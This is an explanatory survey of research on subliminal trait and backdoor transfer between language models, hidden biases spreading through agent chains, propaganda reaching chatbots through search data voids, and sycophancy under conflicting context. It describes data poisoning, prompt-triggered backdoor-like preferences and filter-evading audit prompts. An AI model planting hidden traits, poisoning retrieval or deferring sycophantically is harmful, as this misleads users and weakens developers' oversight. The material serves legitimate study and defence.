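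The numbers contain no obvious code. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. But a difference too small to see in one list can add up over many. Suppose each list is on average 0.1% more probable coming from a panda-loving teacher than from an ordinary one. The student trains on 10,000 lists, so the whole set would be about 22,000 times more probable coming from the panda-loving teacher (1.001 to the power of 10,000).

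Traits can pass through other material too. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect when teachers wrote chess moves. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases of ordinary text passed on two of five animal preferences strongly, two weakly and one not at all. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), students can also acquire backdoors and skills from unrelated data. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, though students never matched their teachers.

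A trait can also pass to a student that never sees text by the model that has the trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students trained only on their own outputs, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored those outputs. Of the 48 combinations of student, trait and material tested, 46 passed an initial check, and the trait reached the student in 17 of those. This matters for post-training, where developers often use one model to grade another.

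### Why imitation passes on more than it shows

A short calculation shows how a teacher model can pass a trait to a student. The two models start with the same weights. Let d be the list of small weight changes that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd.

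The student changes its own weights by s to reduce the squared error, ½‖Jd − Js‖². At the start s is zero, and the slope of the error there is −JᵀJd. One step of training with learning rate η goes down that slope:

s = ηJᵀJd

To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

dᵀs = ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless Jd is zero, meaning that the teacher's changes do not affect the outputs. The calculation does not depend on what the outputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, d is also the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so, to a first approximation, imitation cannot weaken the trait. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a version of this argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* and credit the original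 proof to Cloud and colleagues.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its tendency to write a certain number, its number score, is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b by 0.1, so d = (0, 0.1) and the teacher's number score also rises to 0.1. The student is trained only to match that number score. Since J = (1, 1), JᵀJd = (0.1, 0.1), and a learning rate of 0.5 raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its number score is then 0.1, the same as the teacher's, and its preference for owls is 0.05, half the teacher's.

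Suppose a different student has a number score of a − b. To bring the score to 0.1, training raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05. The student then matches the numbers perfectly, but its preference for owls weakens. The effect on this preference depends on how the student's weights connect numbers to owls, and a model with a different starting point may connect them differently.

Li, Ying and colleagues tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave each network extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher only on digits. The student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. It recognised 75.16% of digits if it had started with the teacher's initial weights, but 9.52%, about the 10% expected from guessing, if it had started with different ones.

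Training on the same number can also affect different language models differently. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They trained models on truly random numbers but excluded those that they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal, and this changed the models' stated favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even between those made by the same recipe with a different random seed.

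The calculation covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. Zhang and Chen found that small networks learned more from a teacher the further it moved from their shared starting point, up to a certain distance, after which they learned less. The teacher's outputs can also contain too little information about a trait for students to pick it up. In another test, Zhang and Chen taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to imitate only its answers about digits. A narrow network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and networks of a type common in image recognition picked up almost none.

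The owl experiment doesn't exactly fit the calculation either, because an instruction changes the teacher's context, not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests how the two might connect. An instruction to love cats works much like adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar pattern by itself. Removing the pattern from the student removed nearly all of the preference. This may not explain every case, since the best such pattern tested in *Beyond Owls* raised letter-counting accuracy only to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student.

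### When the effect fails

The replications show that subliminal learning is real but unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in the French model Ministral. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and also found that transfer varied widely in strength. Related traits formed clusters, so a student may acquire a trait similar to its teacher's instead of the same one.

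*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection. LoRA is a popular training method that uses little compute. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small add-on, whose size, called its rank, limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

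The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt. By the behavioural standard, this is closer to a backdoor than to a stable preference. A developer looking for inherited traits should therefore test a model with the system prompt used in training as well as with others.

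"Artifact" is too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole. The small digit networks acquired hidden abilities without LoRA, and Nief and colleagues could not check what happens inside OpenAI's training service, where Cloud and colleagues found their most reliable effects. But the objection is convincing for openly available language models. The most striking figures, such as 91% for cats, therefore show what can happen under favourable settings but are little guide to how often it happens in practice.

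### A hidden bias in a chain of agents

Hidden associations can also affect models that are not in training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) first told a model to favour each three-digit number from 000 to 999 in turn. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to favour 613, for example, made it more likely to call the lion its favourite animal. The researchers then kept the ten numbers with the strongest effect for each of ten animals.

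They then set up six copies of the model in a chain. They instructed the first agent to favour one of the numbers and asked it to spread its enthusiasm. It wrote to the second agent, which wrote to the third, and so on. In another version, replies also travelled back along the chain. After each conversation, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal and discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

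Talking about any number can change which animal an agent names, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about randomly chosen numbers. The table shows how many times more often, on average, agents in the one-way chain named the target animal after conversations about the selected numbers than after conversations about random ones.

| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
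|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias mostly weakened with distance. It was still statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth. Letting replies travel back made no significant difference. Weckbecker and colleagues also report much larger multiples, up to 437 for a sixth agent, but these are relative to a model that has had no conversation, and random numbers produced large increases in the same cases.

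The iterated learning model would predict this decline if we treat each agent's default preferences as the prior. The bias would last only if something renewed it along the way, such as an agent that keeps the number in its memory file.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers that had made the model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. After the conversation, the first agent answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with the "deceitful" numbers and 71.8% with the "truthful" ones. For the third agent, the figures were 73.8% and 74.2%. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. A model with a neutral instruction and no conversation scored 78.7%, so most of the loss came from the conversation about numbers, regardless of which number was used. The paper's original subtitle mentioned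 "Viral Misalignment", but the conference version of *Thought Virus* mentions only "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which describes the results better.

### Spreading without being understood

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from text in which neither a human reader nor a filter can find it. Most accounts of how ideas spread assume instead that the learner takes in an idea's content. A content bias, for instance, can favour a frightening story only if the learner notices that it is frightening.

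Researchers in memetics have trouble identifying the replicator. In *Thought Virus*, the agents openly passed on their liking for the number 613, and a liking for lions was a side effect in one kind of model. Agents built on a different model could copy the liking for 613 just as faithfully but end up preferring another animal, or none.

Sperber's account fits better, because the student produces the trait from connections already in its weights. But Sperber's cake-baking guest already had the recipe, whereas the student gets the information from its teacher and does not develop the preference when trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Only a student with suitable weights can use that information. The mathematics of iterated learning applies unchanged, since it requires only that teachers with different traits produce data with different probabilities, not that either teacher or student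 can identify the trait in the data.

Selection can also spread such traits indirectly. If a developer picks a teacher model because it writes good code, its student models may inherit its other habits along with its coding ability. Those habits could become common in a family of models even though no reader, rater or filter favoured them. Jansson's point that ideas spread together would then apply even when only one of them is visible.

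Hidden traits pass only between models with similar weights, which limits how far they can spread. People do not share a model's weights, so reading a model's lists of numbers should not give a person its preference for owls. Developers usually start pretraining a new model from random weights, so an older model's text on the web is also unlikely to pass on hidden traits this way. The risk is greatest when a company trains copies of one model on each other's outputs, but the company can at least record which model wrote which data.

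## Propaganda in the pages chatbots look up

Most chatbots can search the web, so a new page can change their answers the same day it is published, without any retraining. Since 2025 several groups have measured how often this brings Russian propaganda into chatbots' answers. Their figures range from a few per cent to about 70%, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

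### From a question to an answer

To retrieve information, the model first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query and by signs of quality, such as links from other sites. The chatbot's software selects a few of the top pages, or passages from them, and adds them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer from this material and from what it learned in training, often with links.

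A page can drop out at any step, so one that appears in the search results may have no effect on the answer. The links in an answer are also an incomplete record of the sources used. When the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to infer the model's sources from the text of its answers.

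Suppose a chatbot reads the top ten search results, and the search engine ranks reliable pages above planted ones. If 1,000 reliable pages cover a subject, 250 planted pages would all miss the top ten, although they would make up 20% of the training text on that subject. If only two reliable pages cover it, eight planted pages can fill the rest of the top ten, whereas implanting a false belief through training usually took thousands of documents.

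A data void is a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever someone has written to fill the gap. Researchers first used the term for search engines. The invented disease bixonimania was a data void. Advertisers exploit voids too. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes an invented fitness tracker that chatbots recommended within hours. Some still recommended it a day after the fraud became public.

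Voids commonly form around events that never happened. In the summer of 2026, Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Newspapers rarely report that a village has not been captured, so a search for "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" matches the pages that claim it was.

GDI asked Mistral Large this question eight times. Some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, some added a warning, and some found no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation.

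### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

In February 2024 Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed 193 websites spreading pro-Kremlin narratives across Europe, according to Ridl, a website about Russian affairs. Researchers now call them the Pravda network. An overview by UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes a network of about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries, with content drawn from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) quotes an estimate that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year.

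Many researchers suspect that the network writes more for machines than for people. They call this LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text so that language models will repeat it. The term covers both data poisoning and publishing for search engines. Publishing for search engines changes only the answers to questions that lead to the planted pages.

The idea became widely known in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised this figure because NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. The flyingpenguin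 blog post *Haversack of RAG* adds that NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to be counted as repeating it.

Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own small audit. In April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to four chatbots, running four copies of each in Britain and four in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Microsoft's Copilot, but only four of those answers used the links to support the claim.

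Of those 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts the researchers wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three prompts about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does.

The evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out grooming. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots through search would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues note that people may create some voids deliberately. The audit is better evidence against the idea that the network has changed what models say about the war in general.

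### Four larger audits

In 2026 other groups asked chatbots many more questions. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, tested claims from one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. GDI asked about claims promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly covered by the mainstream press.

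*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) tested chatbots with ordinary election questions before and after Latvia's parliamentary vote in October. The researchers worked for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, usually called StratCom. The largest audit is by two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro (2026), who published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December and summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their software generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine.

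| Audit | Questions | Answers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, July | 50 false narratives from one sanctioned organisation, in English, French and German | 3,000 from five models | Answers that endorsed the narrative or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October | Contested or false claims chosen because they fall in data voids | 128 from each of two models | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
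| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November | 54 questions about Latvia's election, in three languages | 18,263 from four assistants | Answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December | 6,000 questions from propaganda and from ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Answers that agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% for questions based on propaganda, lower for ordinary ones |

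Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem, mainly because they asked too few questions. A small sample makes an estimate less certain but does not by itself raise it. GDI's choice of questions did raise its estimate, because it looked for the topics on which retrieval is weakest. Its 70% figure applies to those topics and does not measure how often people encounter propaganda in normal use.

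### One model, three rates

The figures also differ because repeating a claim is not the same as endorsing it. In GDI's results, Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, or about 90. It presented the claim as true in about 25 of those (28%), questioned or contradicted it in about 54 (60%), and reported it without comment in the rest. Claude therefore endorsed the claim in about 20% of all the answers. Mistral repeated claims at almost the same rate but, by the same calculation, endorsed them in about 34% of all its answers, so it could mislead readers much more often.

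Now suppose that another auditor tests Claude on a broader set of questions. Let v be the share that fall in data voids, a the rate at which the model endorses false claims on those questions, and b the rate on all others. The overall rate is

v × a + (1 − v) × b

If 5% of the questions fall in voids, a is 20% and b is 1%, the result is about 2%. The same model can score 70%, 20% or 2%, and all three figures are correct. The 5% and 1% are invented for illustration, because AI companies do not publish how often users ask about obscure claims. Without that number, nobody can convert GDI's result into a rate for everyday use.

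A test in Armenia shows the same effect with real questions. Hovhannisyan and colleagues at the news site CivilNet tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven disinformation narratives from before the country's 2026 election. They asked twice in each of three languages, using three kinds of prompt. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to questions with a false premise. When the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for the narrative, they produced propaganda in 53.3% of answers.

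The last figure mostly measures whether a chatbot will write propaganda on request. This matters for people who want to produce it in bulk, but the user who asks for it is not being misled. The 7.2% comes almost entirely from one narrative. Of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 were about the claim that world-famous artists had criticised Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, which had spread through doctored videos of rock stars. The chatbots got that question wrong in 11 of 24 answers (46%), but got the other six narratives wrong in only 1 of about 144. An auditor who chose different narratives could have reported either rate.

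Hovhannisyan and colleagues could not trace some of the errors about Pashinyan to any page. Gemini named two artists as critics, but a search of public sources found no critical statements by either. When a question assumes that critics exist, a model may supply plausible names, much as people add missing details when they retell a story. An audit that counts every false answer as successful propaganda would attribute these errors to propagandists too.

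People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine, which returns the same pages without a rebuttal. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared the two using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

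### The language of the question

In the StratCom results, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain the pattern. The language of the question had a large effect. For 52 of the 54 questions, answers in Russian cited such sources more often than answers in Latvian. On whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the share reached 80%, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article by Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda.

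A query in Russian mostly matches pages in Russian, and the Russian state and its allies publish many of them. A subject can therefore have plenty of reliable coverage in one language and little in another. State media affects training data in a similar way, but its effect through search can change as soon as the search results do.

StratCom repeated the test during Sweden's election and found that 20.9% of the Russian answers cited hostile-state sources, compared with 0.1% of the Swedish answers and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. The problem is therefore not common to all minority languages. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found a similar gap in September 2026, when Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. Policy Genome points out that a saved search result does not prove the model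 read the page.

The pages available on the web are only part of the explanation, because the four assistants had the same web to search but cited hostile-state sources at very different rates. Gemini cited them in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI search in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. Propastop suggests that Claude's search or filtering had changed. If so, a company can remove much of this material quickly.

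The results also depend on what counts as a hostile source. If only sources owned by a hostile state count, the Russian figure falls from 34.6% to 17.8%. The most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the StratCom researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. This helps explain an apparent contradiction with Greene and Shapiro, who found that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains. They asked about Ukraine and looked for Kremlin-linked sites, while Gemini's 57.5% is for Russian answers about Latvia and includes outlets like bb.lv.

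A chatbot may also cite a Russian state body without making its answer less accurate. Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission to explain how Latvia elects its parliament, although Latvian official sources provide the same information. The factual answers that the StratCom researchers could check were mostly correct. Such citations still give the state body credibility as a source, which could matter when a reader follows the link or comes across the same source on a more disputed subject.

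*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) tested whether AI systems favour state media in many more countries. The study combines ownership records for 9,761 news outlets with counts of how often AI systems cite them, and it estimates how concentrated the news market is in 77 countries. With English prompts, the systems did not favour state-controlled outlets once Carragher adjusted for each outlet's traffic.

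A second dataset, of real users' questions, gave a different result. When people asked in their country's own language, AI systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State outlets received 1.01 times the citations their traffic would predict and commercial outlets 0.61 times, so the gap came mainly from the low citation rate of commercial outlets. State-controlled media received 16.7% of these citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English.

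This result is based on 2,961 citations from 16 countries, not 77. Russia and China account for most of the difference between languages, and Carragher warns that statistical claims from this dataset are hard to defend. The study supports the StratCom finding about Russian but gives little reason to expect the same in most other languages.

### Pages written for chatbots

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer because someone aimed it at chatbots, or because a search engine found pages written for human readers. Most of the StratCom evidence supports the second explanation. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile-state citations, far fewer than openly Russian sources such as Sputnik and the foreign ministry. If someone had timed a campaign to influence voters, citations of hostile sources should also have risen before the election, but they did not.

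The best evidence of intent comes from leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents dated from May 2023 to April 2026. According to its report, reprinted by Jewish World Review, the documents suggest a move from spreading false stories on social media towards controlling the sources that search engines and language models rely on. The plans included networks of fake Wikipedia-style reference sites, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026).

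These files are good evidence of what the company wanted to do, but weak evidence that it succeeded, because a contractor has a reason to promise its client a large effect. Alyukov and colleagues note that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate the campaigns' influence to justify their budgets.

Miller and colleagues argue that the Foundation to Battle Injustice also designed its pages for machines. A later summary, *AI Manipulation* (Miller 2026), reports that 98% of the pages they checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This claim is based on a line of code, "max-snippet:-1", which lets search engines show a preview of any length. flyingpenguin points out that a common plugin for the website software WordPress adds this line automatically, and that it also appears on Demos's own page about the report. The Euronews article that first covered the study has the same line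 in its code. The setting therefore shows only that the pages follow ordinary web practice.

Miller's other evidence is more persuasive. The models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, across a group of sites that supported one another. Copying a story to many sites can make one source look like several. But this also fools human readers, so it does not show that chatbots were the main target.

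The blog post also objects that Miller and colleagues never checked whether the models had looked the claims up or learned them in training. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search on but the suspect sites blocked. If a false answer appears only when the model can reach those sites, retrieval caused it. If it appears with search off, the model probably learned the claim in training or made it up.

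To test for deliberate targeting, researchers would need to know more about the pages. They could compare pages that a group had optimised for chatbots with plain copies of the same text, and see which ones the search engines picked. Companies already sell such optimisation to advertisers as "generative engine optimisation". According to The Cipher Brief, one Chinese provider guarantees its clients a top-three recommendation on any AI platform.

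### Blocking, labelling and rebutting

The simplest remedy is a list of sites that a chatbot may not use. Governments have already made some lists, but chatbots often use the listed sites anyway. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, yet Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

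GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Perhaps other sites carried the same claims, or the wording of the questions was enough to prompt agreement.

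Lists also miss sources such as bb.lv, which a hostile state does not own. To exclude them, a company has to judge their content, and this raises a dispute over who defines propaganda, just as filtering training data does. An outlet can also move to a new domain faster than anyone can update the list.

Labelling a source avoids some of these problems because the source stays in place and the reader learns who controls it. This works even when the information is correct, as with Russia's election commission. Labels are currently rare. Of the answers StratCom examined that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, only 5.4% identified them as such. Alyukov and colleagues found the same weakness in 30 answers that linked to the Pravda network but did not support the false claim. One explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the claim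 as one of a set of "conflicting reports".

A rebuttal in the answer itself helps readers who never open the links. Its quality depends on how the model weighs a retrieved page against what it has learned, and on whether contrary evidence exists. In a data void, there may be none. The model can then state that every report traces back to one interested party, as Claude did with Volnoye. It can do this without a list and without knowing whether the claim is true.

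Alyukov and colleagues also suggest filling the voids, for example by having search engines work with news organisations on subjects that lack reliable coverage. This should help with invented events, but less with the language gap. Claude, for example, cited the Russian commission on a subject that Latvian authorities had already covered. A chatbot could search in several languages, whatever language the user writes in, and translate what it finds. The StratCom figures suggest that this would help Russian speakers in Latvia, though none of these audits tested it.

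Checking for independent confirmation can also fail. If one organisation's story appears on dozens of sites under different names, a model that counts sites will treat the copies as independent confirmation. To avoid this, it would have to trace each version to its origin, which publishers who copy the story have reason to hide.

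## Changing a model's mind in conversation

A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's context contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a retrieved page may give a different date, or a user may insist that an answer is wrong. In tests up to 2025, models often dropped correct answers after a few messages. Some newer models keep correct answers for longer, but resistance to misleading claims can also make a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

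### Three reasons for a changed answer

Suppose a model gives Madrid as the capital of Spain, a user replies that the capital is Barcelona, and the model agrees. The model may have treated the reply as evidence, which is often sensible because users know about recent events and local details that the training data lacks. It may instead have given the claim extra weight because the user believes it, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may be playing along, as it would in a story set in an imaginary Spain.

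It takes further tests to tell which of these happened. If the model is responding to evidence, a more reliable source should shift its answer more. If it is deferring to the user, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else. If it is playing a role, it should go back to saying Madrid when the user ends the game or asks where to find a Spanish ministry.

Early tests mostly didn't separate these causes. Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model argue for a false answer over several rounds, using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested documents instead of arguments. Models accepted text that contradicted what they had learned if it looked convincing. When documents disagreed, the models leaned towards the majority and towards whatever matched their existing knowledge.

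### How far a message should move a model

Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A message's likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving that message if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. On a logarithmic scale, the update is an addition:

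log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The weight of evidence is the change in log-odds it produces. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this measure to models reading research results.

Suppose a model is 95% sure of a truth, so it gives the competing falsehood odds of 1 to 19. It then reads five messages that state the falsehood, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five writers reached their views independently, each message doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 19, or a probability of about 63%. If all five copied the same post, the last four messages add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Whether the five messages should change the model's answer therefore depends on where the writers got their information.

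Real models depart from this standard even after one message. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models. In a typical trial, a model had to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after reading that a calculator had returned 137. The results roughly followed the formula

log-odds after = k × log-odds before + effect of the message

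For a Bayesian, k is 1, because receiving a message is no reason to forget what one already knew. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, k was between 0.20 and 0.65. If k is 0.5, one message with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability of the falsehood in the example from 5% to 31%, while a Bayesian would raise it to only 10%. Even a message with no value as evidence would raise it from 5% to 19%.

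Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones, as the formula predicts, since each new message shrinks the effect of everything before it. Because k was above zero, the models more readily accepted a wrong answer that they already found plausible. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more dangerous than one that makes random mistakes equally often.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models often adopted answers they could identify as wrong. In logic puzzles where checking a solution is easy, all twelve models adopted invalid solutions at least 93% of the time. When asked separately to check those solutions, and allowed to show their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution, although it rejected all of them when asked to check.

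This may reflect how quickly the models answered more than what they can do. On science problems, ten of the twelve wrote almost no working even when they had room for it. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% of the time in the third with the most.

### Five sources or five copies

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested a situation close to the example with five messages. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, they gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They told the models in the prompt which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on each other, so every case had an exact correct answer.

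Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as something in between otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. At the two intermediate levels, where the correct weights are 1.70 and 1.27, both models matched them to within 0.002. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level:

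| Dependence between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Complete (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the starting probability. Of the four models, only the two accurate ones reasoned before answering, so reasoning may explain the difference in accuracy better than size does.

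Telling the model to count each source once did not reliably fix this. It made Opus and Sol perform worse when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. It helped Haiku when the reports depended strongly on each other and hurt it when they did not.

Web pages seldom state how they depend on one another. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a model reads from the number of independent origins behind them. If the same text could have come from one origin or from several, no method can recover the number of origins from the text alone. That number also depends on the claim, since two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim but add independent evidence for another.

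In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) had 13 open models choose between conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

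Other results on repetition are mixed. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that repetition made statements seem truer to Gemma-3-4b but not to GPT-5-nano, and the models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests largely ignored an exact repeat. One possible reason is that a model can check an arithmetic claim but not an invented fact. Agreement among agents that read the same material can also be mistaken for confirmation, according to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026).

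### Evidence or deference

The usual explanation for sycophancy is post-training. As *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) recounts, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people who rate answers tend to prefer those that match their own beliefs. Training on these ratings therefore rewards agreement. This training is probably not the only cause, since models tend to repeat users' views even before it.

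To measure deference, researchers have to separate it from reasonable updating. *Pander Score* (2026) keeps the proposition fixed and measures how closely a model's expressed confidence follows the confidence implied by the user's question. It uses log-odds because similar changes in probability can require very different amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 55% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but going from 95% to 99% takes one of 5.2. *BASIL* (2025) also controls for the change that the user's information would justify. It found that sycophancy usually increased errors in models that already updated too much.

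Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the most direct test of the cause in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They used four models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer, keeping the claim the same but varying its source. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

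This suggests that much of what looks like flattery is a general tendency to accept what is in the context. Some of it is still deference to the user, because the same unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

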